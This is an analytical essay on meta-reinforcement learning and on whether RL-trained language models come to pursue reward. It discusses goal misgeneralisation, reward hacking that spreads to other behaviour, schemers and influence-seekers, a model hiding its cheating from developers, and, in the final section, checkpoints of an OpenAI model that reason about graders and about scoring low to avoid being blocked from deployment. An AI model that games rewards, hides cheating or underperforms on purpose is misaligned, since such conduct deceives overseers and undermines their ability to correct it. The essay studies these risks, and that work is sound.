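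The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper, and Webshop (a simulated online shop). They compared LaMer with ordinary RL, using the same learning algorithm and number of attempts per update for both. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
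|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt and much better on later ones, as expected of an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. Each method scored higher on the objective it was trained for. With the weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36, LaMer's average score in Minesweeper was 0.60 and ordinary RL's was 0.54. On the first attempt alone, ordinary RL scored 0.52 and LaMer scored 0.44. A developer who trains on single attempts should therefore expect a model that makes little use of a second chance, even if training works perfectly.

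In Sokoban, the whole board is visible and there are no hidden facts to discover, so LaMer's gains there more likely come from recognising that a plan has failed and choosing another.

The results also suggest that LaMer's agents are not close to optimal. They succeeded within three attempts in 80.5 per cent of Minesweeper games when their context held only the written reflections. The rate fell to 74.4 per cent when the full record of earlier attempts was added. Extra information can't make an ideal Bayesian do worse, because it can ignore what it doesn't need.

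The results for different discount factors also suggest that training did not always reach the optimum. With a factor of 1 instead of 0.6, and no discounting within an attempt, the objective would be the probability of success within three attempts. If training always reached the optimum, that setting would give the best result on this measure. A high factor of 0.9 did best in Minesweeper, but intermediate values such as 0.6 did best in Sokoban and Webshop. Lower values may have made learning easier even though they described the goal less accurately.

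Jiang and colleagues also found some transfer to new tasks. In a text-based household simulation, they trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer's success rate was 81.0 per cent on chores that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 per cent for ordinary RL, and 50.2 per cent on chores that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0 per cent.

### Learning to learn new games

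Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested transfer between games that differ more from one another. Their method, ORBIT, gives the model three episodes of the same game and a reward equal to the number of successes. It keeps the full record in context and does not require the model to write a reflection. They trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two new games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

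Training lasted only 100 steps, with no KL penalty. The table gives the success rate in the third episode for an 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison model trained on the same games but with rewards for single episodes.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single-episode RL | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The Mastermind result is the clearest evidence so far that a short RL run can improve a language model's general ability to adapt in context. Single-episode RL made the model slightly worse at the game, while ORBIT more than doubled its success rate. A 14-billion-parameter ORBIT model matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model from late 2025. That comparison may overstate ORBIT's performance, because when testing different model sizes, the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its results on the test games.

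The evidence that ORBIT improved exploration is weaker. After failing in the first episode, the original model visited an average of 1.64 new positions in the second, compared with 4.11 after single-episode RL and 4.69 after ORBIT. Single-episode RL alone produced about four-fifths of the increase. ORBIT's larger advantage in success rates may come more from using its history well than from collecting more of it. The count of new positions also does not measure how useful each one was.

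### Distance from the Bayes-optimal policy

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model with RL and then measured how far its behaviour is from an exactly computed Bayes-optimal policy. Lin and colleagues come closest. For Mastermind, they computed an ideal player by working through every possible guess and answer and planning over the resulting beliefs. But they report only the average of its success and that of a maze planner, which uses hand-chosen bonuses for entering new cells and is not a Bayes-optimal benchmark.

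Their Mastermind game is simple enough to compare ORBIT roughly with a Bayes-optimal player. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possibilities, and each episode allows three guesses. The feedback on the first guess leaves at most 36 possible codes, and a well-chosen second guess reduces those 36 to at most 11. If the code stays the same across episodes, as the set-up implies, a Bayes-optimal player should know it after the six guesses of the first two episodes and succeed in the third almost every time. ORBIT's 0.59 is a large improvement over 0.27 but still far below this standard.

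*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) reports the gap in reward between trained language models and an optimal policy, including on tasks where the model cannot see everything relevant. However, the models learned from supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, and their prompts contained two example runs. In five-step tasks, the gap was about 3 per cent when the examples came from the optimal policy, but it stayed at around 20 per cent when they came from a random policy, even after training on 3,200 tasks. Good examples may have given the model information it would otherwise have had to find itself.

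*The State of Reinforcement Finetuning for Transformer-Based Agents* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares RL fine-tuning methods for pretrained transformer agents in meta-RL environments and reports consistent improvements from a method that combines RL with supervised training. The agents learn from small, fixed sets of recorded experience, so they cannot test exploratory actions that are missing from the records. This setup is closer to how language models are pretrained and fine-tuned than the experiments that start from random weights, but the paper still does not compare its agents with a Bayes-optimal policy.

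That comparison would be practical with bandits. Chen and colleagues trained on ordinary rewards with independent arms and a constant discount, and they treated each game as part of an endless one. The Gittins index policy is exactly Bayes-optimal for that objective, so researchers could add it as a baseline without training anything new. They could also solve the 50-pull game directly for arms that either succeed or fail. Five arms give about 63 billion combinations of successes and failures, but treating the arms as interchangeable reduces this to roughly half a billion, which an ordinary server could handle. Researchers could then give the trained model and the optimal policy the same histories and measure how much expected return each of the model's choices loses.

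## Whether Bayes-optimal behaviour reveals an objective

The evidence so far suggests that language-model RL usually ends before it reaches its optimum. But suppose a model did reach it. Someone could then argue from its Bayes-optimal behaviour to its goals:

1. RL on a broad mix of tasks is meta-training.
2. The optimum of meta-training is a Bayes-optimal policy.
3. Training reaches this optimum.
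4. A Bayes-optimal agent acts as if it were maximising its expected training return.
5. An agent that acts this way has training return as its objective.

If all five premises are true, the model is reward-seeking, meaning it acts in order to score well on whatever the training process rewards.

Premises 1 and 2 hold under the conditions described earlier, such as hidden tasks and a network that can represent the optimal policy. Premise 3 is the assumption of full convergence. Premise 4 is nearly a definition, but it covers only the histories the agent reaches in training. Premise 5 is the step from behaviour to goals, and it can be false even if the other four are true.

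### Arguments for and against reward-seeking

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers an advanced agent that learns what its goal is and plans in an environment it does not fully know. Suppose people send the agent a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take control of the reward signal. But the argument assumes that the agent already has hypotheses about its goal and makes plans to achieve it, which is much of what premise 5 would have to establish.

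*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* describes taking control of the reward as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". This claim, too, is about agents that already maximise reward, and it does not establish that RL produces them.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that RL does not, in general, produce agents that pursue reward. Instead, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens its ability to recognise trash and its tendency to seek it out, so the robot may end up pursuing trash rather than reward. The argument is about how training shapes a network, but the example also applies to optimal behaviour, because a robot whose only goal is to collect trash as efficiently as possible can earn the highest possible return.

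Meta-RL gives premise 5 some support. In RL², the network receives each reward as an input, and a bandit agent has to track its rewards to adapt. Training might therefore produce a second learner inside the network that uses the rewards it receives to plan how to get more. This is less likely for a language model that never receives its score as an input during a task.

### Acting as if

Describing an agent as acting "as if" it wanted something can be useful even if the agent doesn't literally want it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict how bears will respond to a warmer climate, whether or not bears hold that belief. Ortega and colleagues also describe meta-trained networks as behaving as if they had a probabilistic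 model.

The game with two pulls and a known arm at 0.55 shows how little an agent needs in order to act as if it were maximising return. A table with three entries is enough:

- At the start, pull the unknown arm.
- If it paid, pull it again.
- If it did not pay, pull the known arm.

An agent that follows this table is Bayes-optimal, yet the table contains no probabilities, rewards or goal. A planner that calculates each option's expected return makes the same pulls and earns the same 1.108.

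The two agents behave differently if someone raises the known arm's payment probability to 0.7 and announces the change. The planner takes the known arm twice and earns 1.400 on average. The agent with the table still tries the unknown arm first and earns 1.183 on average. The planner represents return and pursues it, while the other agent only follows stored actions that maximised return before the change.

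A lookup table is impractical when there are many possible histories, so a network trained on a broad mix of tasks probably does something more general. Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks' memory held roughly the same information as a Bayesian belief. This is evidence about the networks' beliefs, but it doesn't identify their goals, because agents with many different goals would need to keep the same information.

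### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem researchers usually trace to Ng and Russell (2000). For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it.

More interesting alternative objectives also fit the same behaviour. Suppose an agent values payments in the two-pull game as usual, but also gets a private bonus of 0.1 the first time it tries the unknown arm. With the known arm at 0.55, it pulls the unknown arm first, then stays after a success and switches after a failure, exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent. The bonus doesn't change the agent's return, so training on return creates no pressure to remove it.

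The bonus changes the agent's choice when the known arm pays with probability 0.58. Taking the known arm twice maximises expected return, at 1.160, but the agent with the bonus still explores and earns only 1.123 on average. The bonus also changes its choice at 0.55 if someone else makes the first pull on the known arm. The agent then tries the unknown arm, although the known arm has the higher expected payment. Neither situation occurs when the agent itself plays the training game.

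Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with an optimal policy. They assume that an observer knows the environment and sees an optimal policy that uses every optimal action. The observer can then conclude only that the true reward makes those actions optimal and all others worse. The reward is almost unconstrained in states that the policy never visits.

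This ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, since every reward that fits will produce one. It can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. These three rewards give the action the same expected value:

| Reward for X | Reward for Y | Average in training | Value if the action always leads to Y |
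|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.5 | −4 |

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of actions change, a reward that fits the old environment can assign any values to those actions in the new one. The result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

A model's developer knows the training reward, while an outside observer may have only the model's behaviour. If the model is fully trained, that reward is one objective that fits its behaviour. But many others fit equally well, so the developer still doesn't know which objective the model pursues, if any.

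### Trading beliefs against stakes

Goals and beliefs can also compensate for each other. Suppose an agent faces either task A or task B and does not know which. Its stake in a task is how much it values each unit of reward there. To compare policies, it adds up the following quantity for the two tasks:

belief in the task × stake in the task × expected return of the policy in that task.

A Bayes-optimal agent's choices depend only on the product of the probability and the stake it gives each task. Suppose there are two tasks, A and B. Agent 1 gives each task a probability of 0.5 and a stake of 1. Agent 2 gives task A a probability of 0.8 and a stake of 0.625, and task B a probability of 0.2 and a stake of 2.5. All four products are 0.5, so the two agents give every policy the same score.

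New evidence does not separate them. Suppose both agents observe something that is three times as likely in task A as in task B.

| After the evidence | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in task A | 0.750 | 0.923 |
| Belief in task B | 0.250 | 0.077 |
| Belief × stake, task A | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| Belief × stake, task B | 0.250 | 0.192 |
| Ratio of A to B | 3 | 3 |

Both of Agent 2's products are now about 0.77 times Agent 1's. Multiplying both by the same number doesn't change which option scores highest, so the agents still make the same choices, including when to explore, as long as they break ties the same way.

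If training samples the tasks equally often and weights their rewards equally, Agent 1 has accurate beliefs and the same reward weights as training. Agent 2's beliefs and reward weights are both wrong, but the errors cancel. Both agents earn the highest possible return, so further training would not correct Agent 2.

The two agents would react differently to new information about the task distribution. Suppose a reliable source tells them that task A now occurs 80 per cent of the time. Agent 1 changes its belief and gives task A four times as much weight as task B. Agent 2 already believed this, so it still gives the tasks equal weight.

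This does not contradict Savage's (1972) theorem, which derives a single set of beliefs and a single utility function from an agent's choices. The theorem requires the value of an outcome to be the same whatever the true state of the world, but Agent 2 values a unit of reward four times as much in task B as in task A. A more basic limit is that such theorems may assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that chooses completely at random, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models*.

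The blog post *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* looks for a uniqueness result specific to meta-training. It finds that only an agent with the correct model of the data is optimal at prediction, which agrees with the earlier derivation. If Agents 1 and 2 had to predict the task, Agent 2 would have a higher loss, and training would correct Agent 2.

The same proof fails for agents trained on reward. The post gives each possible task its own policy and averages these policies according to the agent's belief. It then tries to show that this average beats any alternative when each action's log-probability is weighted by the action's value. Weighting by value breaks the inequality that the proof for prediction relies on. Agents 1 and 2 show that more than one optimal combination exists, which the failed proof alone does not establish.

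The post also analyses which parts of an environment a reward-trained agent has an incentive to model. Under its simplifying assumptions, the agent learns most about how the environment works in important, high-value states, usually early in a task. It may never model details that don't affect the best action. Even an accurate reading of the agent's beliefs could therefore leave out much of the world its goals are supposed to be about.

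### Goals that agree throughout training

Training can also leave open which outcome in the world an agent pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents that learned video games from screen pixels. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in that situation, which separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

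In the game CoinRun, an agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. In every training level, reaching the end had also meant getting the coin, so pursuing either goal gave the same return.

The researchers found other examples in maze games:

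- Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- Another agent received rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it was useful to collect them. When keys were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

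These agents had no memory, so they were not meta-trained in the sense used here. The CoinRun result still bears on premise 5, because a fully converged agent could have the same flaw. If the coin is at the end of every training level, running to the end is Bayes-optimal for that distribution. Some of the other failures would disappear at the optimum. For instance, the maze agents kept heading for the corner even when training put the cheese in a small region around the corner, so they sometimes missed the cheese.

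CoinRun also gives a reason to doubt that a trained system must have a single objective. The training method used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

To decide whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all, the researchers compare two explanations of its behaviour. One is that it maximises some reward, and the other is that it follows a rule with no goal behind it. If maximising a reward explains the behaviour better, they weigh the candidate rewards using Bayes' rule:

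probability of a reward given the behaviour ∝ probability of the behaviour given that reward × prior probability of that reward.

If two goals predict the same behaviour, watching the agent cannot change their relative probability. An observer who initially thought the agent was twice as likely to be pursuing the coin as the end of the level would still think so after watching a million training levels.

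### Wider training distributions

One response is to train on more varied tasks, since each new situation can rule out goals that fit the earlier ones. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and more randomisation reduced it further. This helped because it separated the coin from the end of the level. The original levels already varied in layout and difficulty, but that variety had not been enough.

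At full convergence, even rarer exceptions would be enough to rule out an agent that always ran to the end. Such an agent would lose at most 2 per cent of its return if 2 per cent of coins were elsewhere, and at most 0.02 per cent if 0.02 per cent were, but either loss would make it suboptimal. Such a small difference may go undetected in a real training run, as the earlier calculations for the two-pull game showed.

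In theory, observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments could reveal an agent's objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a result of this kind by Amin and Singh (2016). If the observed environments cover every way in which the environment could respond to actions, the agent's behaviour determines its reward function up to harmless changes, such as doubling every reward. No real training run covers every possible environment, so rival goals can still favour different actions in those it leaves out.

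Even where it works, this reply doesn't favour the goal the developers intended. Consider a model that writes code and gets a reward when the code passes a set of tests. It might pursue any of these goals:

- writing code that works
- passing the tests
- getting a high recorded score

If some tests accept faulty code, trying to write working code will sometimes earn less reward than trying to pass the tests. If the model can sometimes alter the recorded score, and training uses the altered value, pursuing the score will earn the most. Broader training can expose any goal that sometimes conflicts with reward, but seeking reward never does. In this respect, Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation can refute the idea that reward was the goal.

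This is the best argument for the reward-seeking conclusion, but it is still weaker than premise 5. Variety removes only the goals that conflict with reward somewhere in training. For example, one model might seek a high score everywhere, and another only when its situation resembles training. They would behave identically in every training task but could behave very differently in use, where there may be no scorer. Variety also wouldn't remove a set of habits that covered all the training tasks.

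Changing conditions can make an AI's behaviour hard to predict even when its goal is certain. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best outcome for patients. An observer knows this goal and has seen how each treatment affects outcomes and blood pressure. The observer wants to predict which treatment the AI will choose if all patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

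The researchers built two internal models that fit all the observations. The table shows the average outcome each model would predict for the new patients, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Internal model 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and one with the second would choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also prove conditions under which an observer can rule out a choice despite this uncertainty. This tends to be possible if the new condition was already common in training. So a competent agent's behaviour is evidence of what it will do elsewhere, but the evidence is weaker the more the new situation differs from the old one.

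### World-model theorems

Another reply is that a sufficiently general agent cannot be just a collection of habits. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal as an input and may fail more often than an ideal agent, within a fixed limit.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that a certain action leads to a certain outcome. The agent has to take that action 100 times, and it can commit to getting the outcome either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If the true probability is 0.3, it should commit to "more than k" for k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, so the observer can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent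 switches.

If P is the true probability, n the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent, the error in the extracted probability is at most

square root of [ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and an agent that never does worse than the ideal, the limit is 0.10 with goals of 51 steps and 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent may fail half the time at goals that an ideal agent always achieves, the limit for 51 steps rises only to 0.14. The researchers also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

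The original theorem covers deterministic agents in fully observable environments, so it leaves out the main case here, an agent that doesn't know its task. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and to stochastic agents, though the model extracted from such agents is less accurate. This version also requires competence at far fewer goals.

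These theorems make it hard to believe that a very general agent has no model of the world. They also help separate an agent's beliefs from its stakes. If Agent 2 followed instructions competently, an observer could ask it to bet on the task, with success worth the same in both cases, and learn that its belief in task A was 0.8. Dividing the product, 0.5, by 0.8 would then give the stake, 0.625.

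They give less support to premise 5. The method recovers a world model from an agent's policy and goals that the observer supplies, so it cannot also discover the agent's goals. An agent that can pursue thousands of goals on request may have no particular goal when nobody gives it one. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since such agents can be optimal without knowing any of these probabilities.

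A more accurate world model does not make an agent's goal more likely to be the intended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a more accurate world model can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

### Simplicity

When several goals fit the same behaviour, it seems reasonable to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this is not enough. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any irrationality. With no assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. These three explanations fit every possible policy:

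- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces this policy.
- The agent gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for each action the policy prescribes, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three are about as simple as the policy itself, so a preference for simplicity tends to favour them over a realistic account of the agent's goals and biases. For any realistic account, there is also a similarly complex one in which the agent has the opposite goal and systematically works against it. The argument is partly informal, because an explanation's measured complexity depends on the language used to express it.

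Nobody believes that a successful bandit agent wants to lose and keeps failing at it. We rule this out because of assumptions about how training builds agents, and the agent's choices alone cannot justify doing so. If networks reliably learned some kinds of goal more easily than others, evidence of this could similarly support attributing those goals to an agent over others.

Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn goals that depend on simple features or provide more frequent feedback. The agent that followed colour instead of shape fits this idea, although the researchers did not know in advance which it would follow. It is unclear how simple reward-seeking is for a language model. A single goal of scoring well could cover every training task, while separate goals for each kind of task would take up more of the network. But the model often cannot see its score, so it would have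 to infer from indirect clues what will score well. For many tasks, it may be easier to learn to pursue the visible result, such as a correct proof or a program that runs.

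## What can be said about the goals of an unconverged model

Published evidence suggests that RL fine-tuning usually stops before its objective is fully optimised, so premise 3 of the argument for reward-seeking is probably false for most language models. Without that premise, the theory gives no reason to conclude either that such a model seeks reward or that it doesn't. The answer depends on how partial training affects the model's goals.

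### Four accounts of what RL does to goals

*Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as something that shapes an agent's habits. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably give up doing the task to get reward. A trash-collecting robot would be one if it pressed its own reward button and left the trash on the floor. The essay argues that this is unlikely because rewarding the robot for collecting trash mainly strengthens its pursuit of trash. Selecting agents for high reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward, so the agents may not aim at reward itself, just as most people do not aim to spread their genes even though evolution selected humans for doing so.

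The essay also rejects convergence theorems as a guide to real agents. If such a theorem applied to a person, and the most rewarding experience available were a drug on the other side of the world, learning would eventually make that person travel there and take it. Real agents do not try everything, so many rewarding actions never get reinforced.

In a second account, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) considered that training might produce a learned optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the training reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) draws on this work to distinguish terminal reward-seeking, where reward is the final aim, from instrumental reward-seeking, where a model scores well to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. In the extreme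 case, the model behaves perfectly in training and very differently afterwards.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) proposed a third account, the behavioural selection model. A motive is more likely to survive training if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of motive that could all produce the most strongly reinforced behaviour:

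- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to keep their influence over the model's behaviour.
- Schemers want that influence only because it will help them achieve something else later.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives, such as hard-coding answers to tests or flattering the user.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that simplicity may help decide between them. Every task could reinforce a single goal that applies everywhere. A schemer also needs to check whether scoring well still serves its long-term aim, and if training never exercises that check, the check may gradually disappear. According to the follow-up post, the model leaves out the effects of a system's own reflection, which might be the main source of AI motives.

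The fourth account, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters by pretraining on text, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who use a chatbot are dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

These accounts can overlap. For example, a character could care about its grades, and a learned optimiser could have one of the motives that selection favours. But they suggest different things about longer training.

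| Account | After a little RL | As RL gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shapes habits | Existing habits, some of them stronger | More motives tied to the rewarded activities, with reward itself a minor one |
| Learned optimiser | Possibly no stable goal yet | Better scores in training, while the goal may stay different from reward |
| Behavioural selection | Motives that were already common and useful | Motives that cost reward disappear, and several that do not may remain |
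| Inherited character | The Assistant, slightly adjusted | A character that fits the rewarded behaviour more closely |

### Whether an unconverged model can seek reward

An unconverged model may still be a reward-seeker. Full training might be necessary if RL had to build reward-seeking from nothing, but a pretrained model has been trained on text about exams, graders and software tests, and it may already be able to work out what a grader will reward.

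According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, an agent would most directly become a reward optimiser if it already made some decisions because of reward and training strengthened that way of deciding. The essay acknowledges that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking in many ways, and that starting from a pretrained language model changes the agent's initial computations in a way the author had not yet tried to analyse.

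*Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a toy model. It sorts a model's answers in each environment into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. Let p be the share of reward-seeking answers, R their average reward, and L the average reward of the other answers. The expected reward is

pR + (1 − p)L.

The gradient for the logit of p is p(1 − p)(R − L), the same expression that determined how fast an agent learned to explore. Because p starts small, reward-seeking spreads slowly at first, even if it works better. Meanwhile, the model practises its ordinary skills in most of its answers, so L rises and may reach R before p has grown much.

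Training in many environments can change the outcome if reward-seeking transfers between them and ordinary skills do not. Suppose reward-seeking answers average a reward of 0.8 throughout training, ordinary answers start at 0.5, and p starts at 1 per cent. Each environment provides the same amount of practice, and training follows exact gradients with equal learning rates. The table shows how common reward-seeking is by the time ordinary answers also reach 0.8.

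| Number of environments | Share of reward-seeking answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5.4% |
| 125 | 69% |
| 150 | Over 99.9% |

If p starts at 0.1 per cent, reaching 69 per cent takes about 1,200 environments instead of 125. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it becomes dominant. *Physics of RL* reports the same tendency in simulations where environments differ from one another.

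The average reward in this example is only 0.8, and a model with perfect ordinary skills would earn 1. Reward-seeking can therefore become the dominant pattern while the model is well short of the best policy. Continued training could even reduce reward-seeking if ordinary skills became more successful.

*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including the division of all answers into two kinds. A commenter on the post also suggests that motives specific to one environment may make effective strategies easier to find there, which would slow the spread of reward-seeking. The post's model shows that a lack of convergence does not rule out reward-seeking, but we cannot use it to estimate how often real training produces reward-seekers.

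### Whether an unconverged model keeps its pretrained character

Training changes some behaviours faster than others, so it is also a mistake to assume that the pretrained character still determines how a model behaves after a short RL run. This is true even though Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL kept models close to their starting point.

Suppose four behaviours each have their own logit, and training runs for 100 exact gradient steps with a learning rate of 1. A behaviour's advantage is the extra reward it earns over its alternative.

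| Behaviour | Advantage | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, large advantage | 0.3 | 20% | 95% |
| Common, small advantage | 0.008 | 20% | 22% |
| Rare, large advantage | 0.3 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Rare, small advantage | 0.008 | 1% | 1.0% |

The first behaviour might be writing code to satisfy the visible tests, and the last might be asking a question that occasionally helps. After this training, the model nearly always does the first and otherwise acts much as it did before. Its pretrained character is still a good guide to most of its behaviour, but not to the behaviour that RL rewarded most.

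Such a change can occur even when the average distance from the reference policy is small. If the first behaviour is relevant to only one prompt in 100, raising its probability from 20 to 95 per cent adds about 1.3 to the KL divergence for that prompt, but only 0.013 to the average over all prompts.

A model can also combine an inherited character with a motive from RL. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* discusses whose reward a reward-seeking model would seek. Pretraining text often treats an AI model as a single being with one name, and some developers train a consistent character. A model that starts to seek reward may therefore seek it across all its copies, not only in the current episode.

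Longer RL could narrow this aim if episodes affect one another. For example, developers might give a model a separate reward for admitting that it cheated in an earlier episode. A model that cares about all its copies might hide the cheating so that the developers don't fix the flaw, and so lose that reward. Training could then either make it care only about the current episode or teach it to protect its wider aim by behaving as training requires.

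For near-future reward-seekers, the post tentatively gives a 55 per cent chance that the aim covers only the current episode, a 20 per cent chance of a wider aim that the model does not protect, and a 25 per cent chance of a wider aim that it does protect. These are personal estimates and do not cover how likely a model is to seek reward.

### Why stopping early does not secure the intended goal

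Incomplete training offers no assurance that a model has the goal its developers intended, though someone worried about reward-seeking might welcome it. Full optimisation would at least rule out any goal that sometimes lowers reward in training, while incomplete training may leave such goals in place.

In the earlier CoinRun example, an agent that always ran to the end of the level could not be optimal if 2 per cent of the coins were elsewhere. But a short training run could easily leave that behaviour in place. Suppose an agent pursues the coin in 10 per cent of levels and otherwise runs to the end, which earns 0.02 less reward on average than pursuing the coin. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the agent would need about 660 updates before it pursued the coin half the time. If training stopped after 100 updates, it would still mostly have the wrong goal.

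Stopping training early can prevent some harm, as when DeepSeek trained only briefly on preference scores to avoid reward hacking. But the goals a model has when training stops depend on where it started and which behaviours changed first.

Correcting visible problems and then stopping training may not help either. Redwood Research argues that training against obvious reward-seeking could favour motives that are harder to detect, such as influence-seeking. An influence-seeker would give up reward now if that helped it keep its influence over the model's behaviour.

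### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is about what models learn when training rewards them for exploiting flaws in their tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

If a model cheats on tests and then misbehaves elsewhere, it has learned more than how to cheat on tests, but its behaviour is only indirect evidence about its goals. It might have become a reward-seeker, or it might be acting like the sort of character who cheats. Højmark and colleagues favour an explanation in which models come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

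They also report that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable, can partly reduce the problem. The rewarded behaviour then conflicts less with what the developers appear to want. If describing the same rewarded behaviour differently changes how it spreads, then reward alone does not determine what the model learns. This fits the inherited-character account well, since cheating against instructions suggests a different character from doing what the instructions allow. It is also compatible with the idea that RL strengthens whichever thoughts led to the rewarded action.

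### Reasoning about graders across checkpoints

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied saved copies of a model from part of the RL run that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This part of training focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. They tested the copies in situations that might tempt a model to misbehave, such as falsifying a log to avoid a penalty. They also gave the copies hard engineering tasks and searched their written reasoning.

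A September 2025 report by Apollo Research and OpenAI described an experimental run in which the model did not train on alignment tests. In those tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The corresponding share in the engineering tasks stayed at zero.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as speculating about hidden tests. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of task. Longer reasoning cannot fully explain the increase, because in the log test metagaming rose while reasoning length stayed about the same.

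One comparison suggests that incentives affect how much the model reasons about being evaluated. The researchers told the model that it was being evaluated on a set of questions. In one version, a high score would block its deployment, and in the other, a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model could avoid being blocked by doing badly on purpose.

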